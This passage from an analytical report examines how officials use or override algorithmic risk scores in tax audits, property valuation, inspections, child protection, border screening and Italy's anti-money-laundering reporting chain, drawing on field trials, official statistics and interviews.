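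The reason for the revision is not public. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, repeat the new figures without discussing the old ones. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in a World Bank review also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. Their check shows that the current results follow from the data and code, but not what changed. One possible explanation is that a few large firms account for much of the evasion, so treating a few audits differently, or audits that never took place, changes the average a lot. The gap in the number of audits carried out is more dependable, since it hardly changed between the last two versions.

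That gap shows how officers can override software without rejecting its recommendations, by working on other cases first. Whether this was under-reliance depends on what they knew. If an inspector skipped a firm because it had closed or kept no usable books, the software's choice was poor and the inspector saved the state some money. If the inspector preferred his own selections, the state may have lost revenue. Brockmeyer's earlier abstract reported that the firms' measured characteristics could not explain why fewer of the algorithm's audits took place, which is compatible with both explanations.

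There are also two possible explanations for the detected evasion. The inspectors may have chosen better targets, or they may have worked harder on the cases they chose, partly out of pride in their choice. In Pakistan, hiding the original channel from officers removes one such influence, but it would be harder to hide from inspectors which firms they had picked.

Bachas and colleagues found that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately, not enough to close the gap. They attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. A firm that keeps sales off the books leaves little trace of them in the tax returns the software uses, but an inspector who passes its busy shop every day may have a fair idea of its turnover.

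An IGC overview reports that machine learning could accurately identify ghost firms in an Indian state, but that this did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The models had learned from indicators that only partly matched the violations officials could legally act on.

### Property values in Dakar

A second experiment with the same tax administration gave nearly the opposite result. Senegal taxes property on its annual rental value, and officials in the capital, Dakar, used to estimate that value by looking at a building and talking to the people in it. During a property census between 2021 and 2023, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026, *Discretion versus algorithms*) randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with over 41,600 properties into two groups. In one group, officials estimated values as before. In the other, an algorithm calculated them from satellite images and property features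 that officials recorded on site.

For this second group, the researchers also calculated values with a purely rule-based algorithm, which used only location and built area, without input from the officials. They compared all three methods with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. The mixed method reduced the average gap between the official and assessors' values by 45%, and the rule-based algorithm reduced it by 56%.

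The algorithm that used less information gave a better result in the field, although the one with additional features had fit the assessors' values better when the researchers built them. Officials entered some of the additional features wrongly, and the errors outweighed the benefit. The officials in the mixed method supplied data and did not review the algorithm's output, so the experiment does not directly test human oversight. But officials' own estimates were so poor that giving them a veto would probably have made the values worse.

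Officials consistently undervalued expensive properties the most. As a result, owners in the top fifth faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, although the tax code implies 8.6%. Owners in the bottom fifth faced 3.8%, against an expected 4.4%. Under the pure rule, the rate for the top fifth rose to 6.6%.

Officials undervalued expensive properties mostly because they didn't know what those properties were worth. To test whether wealthy owners were paying for low valuations, Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of properties and asked for estimates. The officials undervalued the expensive ones there too, although nobody could reward them for it. In the field, they undervalued expensive properties by much the same amount whether or not they had met the owner. They also showed another bias, valuing the same photographed property 31% lower when they were told that the owner was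 retired.

Knebelmann and colleagues used the assessors' valuations both to build the algorithms and to judge them, which could favour the algorithms. They therefore tested the algorithms on properties they had not used to build them, and also built versions from values collected in surveys. The survey-based versions were less accurate but still did better than the officials.

The two Senegalese results are compatible because the tasks and the available information were different. Rental value depends heavily on features visible from above, and the property algorithm could learn from 4,916 properties that a professional had already assessed. The audit algorithm had no such examples of evasion, so its designers based the formula on international practice. People were also trying to hide the evasion it was meant to detect. As Knebelmann and colleagues point out, the audit algorithm was compared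 with highly skilled tax officials, while the census staff had less training and lower pay than the assessors who set the standard.

In Dakar, officials using their discretion were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, apparently because they made better use of local information. They came closest to the algorithm's accuracy when they had met the owner or when the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that if the government particularly wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners, officials should value these cheap properties and the algorithm alone should value the rest.

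### Restaurants and children at risk

Customs and tax trials often don't show clearly whether officers who depart from the software know something useful. Two American trials, one of restaurant inspections and one in child protection, give clearer but conflicting answers.

Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, studied health inspectors in Boston, who decide which restaurants to visit. The inspectors first ranked restaurants by how likely they thought violations were. The researchers then mixed the inspectors' top choices with those of two algorithms. One used only each restaurant's average number of past violations, and the other, a machine-learning model, also used Yelp reviews.

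The restaurants the algorithms picked had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors chose, and the simple average did almost as well as the complex model. Yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit an algorithm's choice as one of their own. The researchers found little sign that inspectors were saving travel time, catching up on overdue visits or giving priority to more serious violations, any of which could have made this sensible.

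The inspectors seem to have trusted their own ideas about which kinds of restaurant have violations, and to have rejected suggestions that did not fit. Dutch police officers in a laboratory study likewise trusted advice less when it conflicted with normal police judgement. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation for the inspectors' choices, because the department never told them that an algorithm was involved. The department learned about violations only where inspectors went, but Glaeser and colleagues examined this limitation and concluded that it could not account for the whole difference.

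Discretion did much better in child protection. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial with 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect in one county. Teams of about six social workers had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each family. For a random subset of the reports, they could look up, and were free to ignore, a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to later place the child in foster care.

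Where teams had access to the score, 29% fewer children later went to hospital with an injury, a fall of six percentage points. The teams investigated no more families overall, so the improvement came from choosing better which families to investigate. Hospitals recorded the injuries, which makes this stronger evidence than a count of violations recorded by the officials under study.

The teams improved without following the score closely. They investigated no more of the high-scoring children than teams without access did. The score summarised the family's history with the agency, which seems to have let the teams concentrate on what it left out, such as what was new in the latest call and which adult had custody. Teams without access investigated low-scoring Black children more often than other low-scoring children. Teams with access investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, and this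 caused no measurable increase in harm.

Grimon and Mills also estimated how the algorithm would have performed alone. They deliberately made the estimate generous to the algorithm, and social workers using the score still compared well with it. But the estimate is too imprecise to prove that the social workers improved on the algorithm. The trial firmly establishes only that social workers did better with the score than without it.

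Other agencies may not repeat this success. *Routinized Deference* (2025) compares American child protection agencies before and after they adopted such algorithms, using national data from 2010 to 2023. The number of investigations did not rise after adoption, but the share in which investigators confirmed the allegation fell substantially. The paper argues that caseworkers under time pressure came to defer to the software. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because agencies that adopt an algorithm may be changing in other ways too, and a confirmed allegation is an official's judgement. Still, the county in the trial had involved its staff in designing the tool and explained what the tool left out, steps that a hurried agency could easily skip.

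### When discretion is worth having

Letting officers depart from an alert is valuable if they have relevant information that the software lacks. The social workers had such information because the score excluded the latest call. The Boston inspectors were experienced, but they apparently had no additional information, or at least none that improved their choices. Experience alone is therefore a poor argument for discretion. To justify it, an agency needs to be able to identify the relevant information that its officers have and its software lacks.

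In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases completed on time was five percentage points lower when the algorithm replaced managers' judgement, perhaps because managers knew more about their staff and the work. However, software that helped analysts organise their work by suggesting a completion date for each case raised that share by about four percentage points.

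How much an officer can add also depends on the data used to train the software. When an agency has many cases with reliable answers, as in the Dakar census, software can learn the task and leave little for the officer to correct. Agencies rarely have such data on tax evasion and smuggling, because they see results only for the cases they examine. Officers can therefore add more in audits and customs inspections, but their advantage is limited because their experience comes from the same selected cases.

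A recommendation is of little use if the inspector does not put effort into following it up. In Senegal, inspectors left more algorithm-selected audits undone than audits they had chosen themselves. In Madagascar, inspectors who had only a vague comment or the prospect of an audit scanned more containers but did not find more fraud. In both countries, the recommendation created work for inspectors, who decided how seriously to do it. Laboratory studies usually do not capture this because participants must give an answer in every case, and answering completes the task.

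Officers' incentives determine whether they use their knowledge for the state or for themselves, and the two uses are hard to separate. An inspector who has dealt with the same traders for years knows which ones cheat and which ones will pay bribes. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) found that insiders at Toamasina manipulated which inspector got which declaration, and that inspectors who had served there longer were more likely to take part. Boston moves its inspectors to a different neighbourhood every two years, so they have little time to become friendly with restaurant owners or to learn much about the restaurants.

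## What records and fieldwork show at borders

Few border agencies have run trials like these. Outsiders learn about systems in ordinary use mostly from official statistics and interviews with officers. Occasionally, a fault or sudden change in the software also lets researchers see how decisions respond.

### What happens to a passenger match

Germany's figures on airline booking data are unusually detailed because members of parliament from the Left party regularly ask the government for them. A unit of the Federal Criminal Police Office compares the data with police databases and with search patterns that describe suspicious kinds of travel. Staff review every match before passing it to the border authorities, as European law requires. The table combines the government's answers for 2024, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in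 Deutschland* (2025), and for 2025, in its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after review | 89,982 (42%) | 100,406 (41%) |
| Wanted people whom officers met and identified | 10,426 | 12,819 |
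| Arrests among them | 1,525 | 1,556 |

In 2025 the software flagged about one passenger in 700, and staff discarded 59% of the cases. Staff were therefore not approving everything unread, and their review reduced the number of cases that reached border officers, who would otherwise have received about two and a half times as many. The discard rate also suggests that the software's matches are imprecise.

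The discard rate does not show how many reviews were wrong. Reviewers would discard 59 of every 100 cases if 41 were genuine and they passed on exactly those. They would also discard 59 if 45 were genuine and they passed on 35 of those along with 6 false ones. In the second scenario, they would dismiss 10 genuine cases in every 100, or almost 25,000 in 2025. Nobody at the border follows up discarded matches, so the published figures are consistent with both scenarios.

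The discard rate also depends on the quality of the data. New EU rules will require airlines to send details from passengers' identity documents, which should help validate the booking data. If that removes many false matches, the rate will fall even though reviewers are as careful as before.

The unit seems to have enough time for a real check. If all 100 of the staff it had in June 2026 only reviewed matches, 220 days a year, each would have about 11 cases a day, or about 43 minutes per case. The actual time must be shorter, because the unit also received 7,120 requests to search its stored data in 2025. It is still probably far longer than the minute Brazilian officers had for each declaration.

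The outcomes of the cases that staff passed on are only partly known. About 76,000 concerned wanted objects, probably mostly passports and identity cards reported lost or stolen, and the government has not evaluated the results of these cases. If it counted the total and the object cases in the same way, about 24,000 other cases remain. Officers met and identified a wanted person in 12,819 of them. Some of the 24,000 came from patterns rather than wanted notices, so the share of wanted-person cases in which officers identified the person is between 53% and 65%.

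The others are not necessarily reviewers' mistakes. As the members of parliament pointed out, some people book a flight and never board. Officers may also fail to find a passenger in time. The statistics do not separate these cases from those in which officers stopped the wrong person.

Only about one case in 160 led to an arrest, but this is a poor measure of the software's precision because most of the entries were not requests for an arrest. The entry was a request for officers to carry out a targeted check in 5,408 cases, to find out only where the person was staying in 2,848, and to observe the person discreetly in 2,549.

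A correct match also shows only who the traveller is. Some people the authorities were observing or trying to locate may have done nothing wrong, and a reviewer cannot tell whether that is the case by comparing names and dates of birth.

The figures are least informative about search patterns, the software that most resembles customs risk scoring. The patterns flag people who are not listed in any database. They produced only 2% of the cases in 2025, and the government does not report how many of those were confirmed on review. In October 2025 the government had 83 active patterns, 27 of them for customs. The oldest had been running since December 2021.

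### Belgian officers and the computer's selection

Statistics like these count decisions but do not show how officers work. For *Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police*, Lenjou (2025) spent three months inside Belgian customs, visiting all its central and regional departments and talking to more than 70 officers. Lenjou then interviewed 39 people, including some from the police, businesses and European institutions, so the interviews are not a sample of front-line opinion.

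Belgian officers used to choose which goods to inspect, schedule the inspections and carry them out themselves. Now a central department in Brussels writes risk profiles for the whole country. When a declaration matches one, a regional team refines the proposed inspection, a control room schedules it, and a first-line officer inspects the goods. An officer in the control room told Lenjou that staff there avoid looking at the risk profile unless they have to.

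Some officers feel they have lost their judgement along with their discretion. One said that the first-line service "performs what the computer says". A regional director explained that officers may no longer inspect goods that seem wrong to them unless someone has scheduled the inspection. Officers therefore cannot override the software by opening a suspicious but unflagged container on the spot, even though their own suspicion is most useful for catching frauds that the software misses.

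Lenjou qualifies the complaint by noting that the regional teams bring some local knowledge back into the selection. Many officers also described first-line inspection as one of the hardest jobs in the service, because they must apply everything from import duties to sanctions on Russia. Several saw a benefit in having less power, since a drug gang can no longer rely on one officer to let a container pass. One interviewee said the gang would have to "bribe the entire verification process". The same person named selection as the service most exposed to corruption, so the arrangement may partly move the risk there. Lenjou did not measure bribery, but the inspectors in Madagascar responded less to good advice when more money was at stake, which shows why an agency might accept some loss of local knowledge to make bribery harder.

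Feedback seems to be the weakest part of the Belgian system. First-line officers complained that they often do not know why the software selected the goods. The control room gives them a fixed time for each inspection, including the drive there and finding the consignment. Central staff complained that officers put too little detail in their reports and do not explain why goods did or did not comply.

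These complaints are connected. Suppose a profile selects a container because its declared value looks too low. An officer who does not know the reason searches it for drugs, finds none and reports that the goods comply. The central department may then count the alert as a false positive, although nobody has checked the value. A precision figure based on such records would partly measure how well the departments communicate.

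Interviews cannot show whether Belgian customs finds more or less fraud than before. Officers who used to choose their own inspections may also overrate how well they chose, as Boston's restaurant inspectors seem to have done.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

To find out how much software influences officers, researchers need to know what the officers would have decided if it had recommended something else. A software change that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made on 5 June 2017 comes close to showing this. ICE, which arrests and detains people for immigration violations, uses the software to assess whether someone is likely to flee or be dangerous. Until that day the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but afterwards it never recommended release.

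Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after the change. This design, a regression discontinuity in time, assumes that people ICE arrested just before the change were much like those it arrested just after. The share of people officers released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. If officers had decided independently of the software, that share should have stayed near 10%.

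ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers departed from that recommendation only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Monitoring only the override rate would have shown little change, even though the number of people released halved. As Hausman argues, ICE had changed policy through its software, without the openness such a change would normally need.

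It is less clear that the officers were deferring to a computer. Before the change, they had overridden well over half of its recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Automation bias alone would have led them to follow both. They seem to have followed the tool when it agreed with what they or their superiors preferred. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million ICE detention cases from 2012 to 2016, found that officers' preferences explain changes to the tool, so the officers influenced the tool too.

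Judges behave differently from ICE officers. In one study of criminal bail that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. An ICE officer lacks a judge's independence and answers to a supervisor who can reverse the decision.

Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores, and the data do not include nationality or race. As in any before-and-after comparison, other changes at the same time could also have contributed.

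### Scores that a fault had distorted

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much more willing to disagree with their software. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20 for them. For a time, a fault filled in zeros for parts of some families' histories, so staff saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

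The tool flags the highest-risk cases, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop one. Staff were more sceptical of cases that should not have been flagged, but they still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of flagged cases overall.

Staff coped better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have had a flag about as often when the displayed score was low as when it was high. The investigators' findings support these choices. In the same range of scores, they opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited and for 15% of the others.

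Staff were not just ignoring the tool. After its introduction, the share of the highest-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The "true" score is still only the model's estimate, which may be wrong about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues also calculated it later, from records that had sometimes changed since the call, for example because staff had identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Staff who seemed to spot the fault may sometimes have been relying on information from the call that had not yet reached the database. The family benefits either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that people notice broken software. Most of the errors in the scores were also small.

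### Why one group followed and the other did not

The difference probably depends more on what officers expect a supervisor to do than on whether they need the supervisor's approval. The need for approval does not explain it by itself, because Allegheny staff needed approval to drop a flagged case and still dropped a third of them. ICE supervisors were overruling releases more often, so an officer who disagreed with the tool could expect to do extra work and be overruled.

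The two groups also had different grounds for disagreeing. In Allegheny, the score conflicted with facts that staff could look up, since they still had the original records and the content of the call. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this access and experience as reasons for the result, and wonder whether staff who started with the tool would do as well. At ICE, management had removed an option and the software had not miscalculated anything, so nothing in the file could reveal a mistake.

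Limited capacity may have helped too. Allegheny investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it lacked the capacity to investigate more. If staff had accepted every flag, they would have had to drop other families they were worried about, so they had a reason to compare cases.

Fear of blame probably also led ICE officers to favor detention. If ICE releases someone who then commits a crime, the officer's decision attracts attention, but few people notice a needless detention. In child protection, by contrast, both a missed case of abuse and a wrongful investigation can do visible harm.

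Customs work can resemble either setting. A Brazilian targeting officer who can see the importer's history is in much the same position as the Allegheny staff. A Belgian first-line officer who does not know the reason for an alert and cannot choose what to inspect has fewer grounds to question the alert and less power to act on any doubts.

### Half a minute per wagon in Lithuania

Newer systems raise the same questions, and their operators publish little that would answer them. When all its border posts are open, Lithuanian customs has about 1,000 X-ray images of lorries and railway wagons to review each day. A train can have around 60 wagons, and analysts have at most 30 minutes to review them all, or half a minute each. The World Trade Organization case study *Smarter Screening* describes DIRVA, the software that Lithuanian customs built with the company Novian to help the analysts.

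DIRVA rejects unusable images, reads the wagon's number, finds the matching customs declaration and looks for anomalies. It shows an analyst a risk score as a percentage and a box around any suspicious object, and lists the riskiest wagons first. The analyst always decides whether to repeat the scan and whether to have the wagon opened.

That leaves the analyst with full authority but little time. If an analyst spends two minutes on each of the ten riskiest wagons, ten minutes remain for the other 50, or 12 seconds each, so a wagon that DIRVA wrongly ranks low would get only a glance. The boxes could also mislead the analyst, since airport screeners missed more knives when software had marked the wrong object.

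Document matching is easier to overlook. If DIRVA misreads a wagon's number, the analyst compares the image with the wrong declaration and may have no reason to suspect it. To reduce this risk, the software compares the numbers on both sides of the wagon where it can and checks the scan date. Analysts used to match the documents by hand, which also led to errors.

DIRVA stores analysts' actions, data on the algorithm's performance, and inspection results. Lithuanian Customs could therefore calculate how often analysts disagree with the algorithm and how often each is right, but its *2025 Annual Report* gives neither figure. According to the report, customs X-rayed 76,846 of the 161,758 wagons that arrived through Russia and Belarus that year. The report's performance indicators include the number of new data-analysis methods in use, but not their accuracy.

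India uses similar software at its ports. Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution*, write that officers see the software's results while judging each image themselves, then mark it as suspicious or not. Because officers never record an opinion before seeing those results, their decisions don't show how much the software influenced them. The three authors, who work for Indian customs, report a higher hit rate, meaning that more of the software's predictions lead to a discovery, but give no numbers. They list successes, such as cigarettes found in a cargo of air fresheners, but successes alone don't show how many searches found nothing or how many cigarettes got through.

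### A counterfeit probability in Italy

Italy's customs agency has an app called Autentica 2.0 that estimates from photographs the probability that a product is counterfeit. According to the news agency 9Colonne, the customs agency's head described the app as operational in ports and airports. The description does not cover who then decides what to do with the product, though presumably an officer does.

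In most customs systems the software raises an alert and the officer investigates, but with the app somebody has to photograph the product first, and may do so because it already looks suspicious. An officer could then drop a justified suspicion because the app gives a low probability that the product is counterfeit. As with any alert, the share of high scores that are correct depends on how common counterfeits are among the goods that officers photograph.

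The app's error and override rates do not seem to be public. 9Colonne reports that the agency's inspections recovered nearly 5.5 million counterfeit products in the previous year, but that total reflects all the agency's work, so it can't be used to assess the app.

The agency also uses software that compares scanner images with thousands of patterns and alerts officials to anomalies. Mobili and Parente report in *Ecommerce, with the Customs Authority hunt for fraud even on small parcels* that the agency found discrepancies in 8.3% of the more than 29,000 low-value parcel declarations it analysed in 2023, and in 10.5% of about 45,000 in 2024. These rates don't measure the software's performance. The rise could mean that fraud increased or that the agency chose better targets, and nobody can tell which without a random sample for comparison.

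### The American search for rerouted goods

In August 2026 the White House announced a "detective border", an AI tool to catch goods that exporters send through a third country to avoid American tariffs. Its paper *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) lists data the tool would combine, including shipment records, routing histories, ownership and signs of factory capacity. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) also lists packaging patterns and X-ray images. According to a note by the law firm Cooley, *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* (2026), the tool was still in development in early September.

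The White House describes the tool as support for US Customs and Border Protection, which suggests that officers will decide what to do with its alerts, but it is doubtful how much they can add. During Donald Trump's first term, many companies responded to tariffs on China by moving production to countries such as Vietnam and Cambodia, often into Chinese-owned factories. In the data, a new Chinese-owned factory whose exports to America have risen sharply looks much like a warehouse that only relabels Chinese goods.

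Opening the container may not show where the goods were made either, since a chair looks the same wherever it was assembled. The officer would need production records or a visit to the factory, and even then it can be hard to determine the origin of a product with parts from several countries. An officer at a port who has only the alert and the goods may be able to do little more than agree with the software.

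The scale of the problem is also uncertain. Exiger, which sells supply-chain software, estimates that $75 billion in goods were illegally rerouted between February 2025 and February 2026. Fortune, which reported the estimate, notes that nobody knows how much of the shift in trade is legitimate. Without a reliable base rate, customs cannot predict how many of the tool's alerts will be false.

No error rates for the tool seem to be public, and there can be no record of officers overriding its alerts until they start using it. If officers review its alerts, the Department of Homeland Security could cite that review as a reason for not classifying the tool as "high-impact", as it has done with other tools.

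## From bank alert to financial police investigation

An alert about a payment passes from a bank to a financial intelligence unit and then to the police, while an alert about goods usually stays within one customs service. At each stage, someone has to decide what to do with the payment alert. Italy publishes figures for most of these stages, but not for the alerts that banks close themselves.

### One payment through the chain

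In an invented example, 4,900 euros arrives in an account that a student opened three weeks ago. Twenty minutes later the student sends 4,800 euros of it abroad. The bank's software raises an alert, because criminals often move stolen money through new accounts this way. A bank analyst reads the student's file and either closes the alert or escalates it to the bank's reporting officer. If that officer also suspects money laundering, the bank files a suspicious transaction report with the Unità di Informazione Finanziaria (UIF), the financial intelligence unit at Italy's central bank.

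The UIF compares the report with others in its archive, gives it one of five risk ratings and sends it to investigators. At the Guardia di Finanza, a special currency police unit adds tax, property and police records. It then picks out reports that indicate a probable crime, relate to an existing criminal case, or carry a high risk that a local unit should look into. Most of the others go into a general pool that may be useful in the force's other work.

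The Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze's *Relazione sull'attività di prevenzione del riciclaggio e del finanziamento del terrorismo* (2026) covers 2024, the most recent year with detailed police figures.

| Stage in 2024 | Reports |
|---|---|
| UIF received | 145,401 |
| UIF analysed and passed on | 143,850 |
| Guardia di Finanza sorted, including some from earlier years | 150,215 |
| Guardia di Finanza selected for anti-money-laundering follow-up | 35,156 |
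| Guardia di Finanza followed up | 63,075 |
| – related to an existing criminal case | 9,775 |
| – led to a new criminal case | 1,808 |
| – revealed no violation | 18,395 |

(More reports were followed up than selected, presumably because the larger figure includes older reports and some from the general pool.)

The UIF passed on almost all the reports it received. It passed on about 1,550 fewer than it received, which is roughly how much its backlog grew, so it ranks reports but hardly filters them. After the bank, the police are the first who can decide not to pursue a report.

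About one followed-up report in 35 led to a new criminal case. The ministry counts 71% as useful, because half of them helped with other financial policing and others related to cases already open. This standard is generous, because a report on someone the police are already investigating can count as useful even if it tells them nothing new, and a report can help a tax inspection even if the customer hasn't laundered any money.

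The volume has grown since. The UIF received 162,058 reports in 2025 and analysed 163,888, according to its *Le segnalazioni di operazioni sospette nel 2025* (2026). *Anti-money laundering*, an article in Italy's main business newspaper, Il Sole 24 Ore, gives figures of 90,200 received and 90,049 analysed for the first half of 2026, both records. The Guardia di Finanza (2026) counts 1,723 operations against money laundering between January 2025 and May 2026, in which it reported 4,830 people to prosecutors and arrested 273. It does not say how many of these operations began with a bank's report.

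The money has usually been moved by the time anyone investigates. In 2025, banks and others reported payments worth 100.5 billion euros, of which 95.2 billion had already gone through. The UIF can suspend a payment for up to five working days, but it did so only 16 times that year, for a total of 1.5 million euros.

### How responsibility thins out

An analyst who closes the alert on the student's account may later be blamed for it, whereas escalating the alert leaves the decision to others. The law also encourages escalation, since Italy can fine a business between 30,000 and 300,000 euros for serious or repeated failures to report, while a report made in good faith carries no liability.

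Everyone who handles an alert has some reason to think that the real check happens elsewhere. The bank analyst knows that the UIF will look at the report, and the UIF knows that the police will. A police officer sees that a bank found the payment suspicious and that the UIF gave it a high rating, and could take these for two independent opinions when both may rest on the same alert.

Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. A medical emergency is very different from a queue of alerts, so the experiment only suggests what might happen at a bank.

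An example with invented numbers shows why it would matter. Suppose a careful reviewer lets through 20% of unfounded reports. Two careful reviewers in a row, making independent mistakes, would let through 4%. If each relaxes because of the other and lets through half of the unfounded reports they see, 25% get past both, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would let through alone.

Each later stage of the chain has information that the previous one lacked, so it could find an innocent explanation that the previous stage missed. The bank sees only its own customers, the UIF sees reports from other banks and from abroad, and the police have criminal records. But the UIF rarely asks for more information. In 2025 it sent 5,337 requests to banks and other reporting businesses, or one for every 31 reports it analysed. For most reports, it must have relied on what the bank had sent and what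 was already in its databases.

The student could probably explain the payment best, and the bank can ask about it before filing a report. Once the bank has filed, it is not allowed to tell the student, so a false suspicion can stay on file without the student knowing that there is anything to correct.

### The "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how penalties for silence can make reports less useful. The argument runs as follows:

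1. A bank knows more about its customers than the authorities do, but it cannot be certain which payments are laundering.
2. The authorities may fine a bank that fails to report a laundering payment, but not one that reports an innocent payment.
3. The higher the fine, the weaker the suspicion on which the bank will report.
4. A report does not fully convey how strong the bank's suspicion was, so investigators cannot reliably tell strong reports from weak ones.
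5. As weak reports multiply, investigators with limited time find less laundering. A bank that reports everything gives them no more guidance than one that reports nothing.

For example, suppose a report costs the bank 100 euros to file, and one in ten of the laundering payments it fails to report later comes to light. If the fine is 100,000 euros, each unreported laundering payment costs the bank 10,000 euros on average. Reporting a payment is then cheaper than not reporting it whenever the probability of laundering is above 1%.

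The bank has 10,000 alerts. In 200 of them the probability of laundering is 50%, in 1,800 it is 5%, and in 8,000 it is 0.2%. Investigators have time for 500 reports, choose them at random, and recognise laundering whenever they see it.

| Fine (euros) | Bank reports above | Reports filed | Laundering among them | Laundering found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 190 | about 48 |
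| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 206 | about 10 |

The highest fine produces the most reports but the fewest discoveries. A fine of 1,000 euros would be too low, because the bank would gain nothing by reporting even when it was certain.

High fines also weaken the bank's own checks, because a bank that reports every alert has no reason to pay analysts to read them. Takáts suggests lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of 9,900 euros would cancel the effect of the million-euro fine, since the bank would again report only above 10%.

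Italy's recent figures fit the model loosely. In 2024, the number of reports fell and the share that the UIF rated high or medium-high rose from 41.3% to 45.9%. In 2025, the number of reports rose and the share dropped to 42.1%. The UIF analysed about 20,000 more reports in 2025 than in 2024, but only about 3,000 more received one of the top two ratings.

The growth may have causes other than fear of fines. The UIF attributes it mainly to a few foreign online banks and to cyber fraud. The UIF (2026) linked just over 9,000 reports to fraud in 2021 and more than 30,000 in 2025. It has also been redesigning its ratings, so ratings from different years may not be fully comparable.

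### What weak reports can add

One reply to Takáts is that investigators do not choose reports at random. The UIF's *Presentazione del Direttore dell’Unità di Informazione Finanziaria per l’Italia* (2026) records about 44,400 pieces of positive feedback from the currency police on reports analysed in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 83.6% concerned reports with one of the top two ratings. If each piece of feedback concerned a different report, about 27% of the highly rated reports received positive feedback, compared with 4% of the rest.

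The ratings therefore seem to separate strong reports from weak ones, contrary to the model's assumption that investigators cannot tell them apart. But the comparison probably makes the ratings look more accurate than they are. If the police look harder at highly rated reports, they will find more in them, just as customs officers find more fraud in the declarations they inspect carefully.

One reason for banks to report even weak suspicions is that several weak reports about the same person can together be strong evidence. Suppose one customer in 1,000 launders money, and a bank is 20 times as likely to report a launderer as an honest customer. After one report, the probability that the customer is a launderer is only about 2%. If a second bank independently reports the same person, it rises to about 29%, and a third independent report raises it to 89%. If one of the three banks had kept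 its suspicion to itself, the probability would have stayed at about 29%.

Italian investigators work this way to some extent. The currency police group reports that seem unconnected but may belong to the same scheme. In 2024 they produced 21 such analyses, covering 2,649 reports. The UIF has combined payment data with electronic invoices and found networks of companies that the payments alone did not fully reveal. In online scams, where the victim's money is hard to recover, the UIF's director considers it more effective to piece together the network behind many small reports.

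This does not justify every weak report. The 2,649 reports are fewer than 2% of those the Guardia di Finanza received that year, and the ministry does not say how many of them were weak. The calculation also holds only if the banks became suspicious independently. If three banks use similar software, or all react to the same newspaper article, the second and third reports add little. Treating them as separate evidence could make an innocent person look almost certainly guilty.

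### Backlogs and feedback

Since 2024, the UIF has roughly kept pace with the reports it receives. It analysed about 1,550 fewer than it received in 2024, about 1,830 more in 2025, and about 150 fewer in the first half of 2026. In 2025 it passed on 89.4% of reports within 30 days. Other units have done much worse. Germany's unit, which belongs to the customs service, had about 100,000 unprocessed reports in 2022, and its head left over the affair.

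The UIF says that semi-automated classification helped it keep up. Its figures do not show how many reports an analyst still reads in full. In the same speech, the director warned banks that uncritical use of automated models could make them worse at spotting new kinds of crime, and called more automatic classification at the UIF indispensable. The two positions are compatible, since the police receive a report whatever its rating. However, a low rating that nobody has examined may still lead the police to leave a serious case in the general pool. (The AI Act's strictest duties do not cover most administrative analysis of this kind.)

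Noticing such mistakes depends on the results that come back. Local units of the Guardia di Finanza record a short result for each report they follow up, and the UIF receives these results in aggregate. The 44,400 pieces of positive feedback amount to about 14% of the reports the UIF analysed in the two years. Some of the remaining reports are still under investigation and many were never investigated, so they are not necessarily false. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) estimated that only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the EU led to further investigation.

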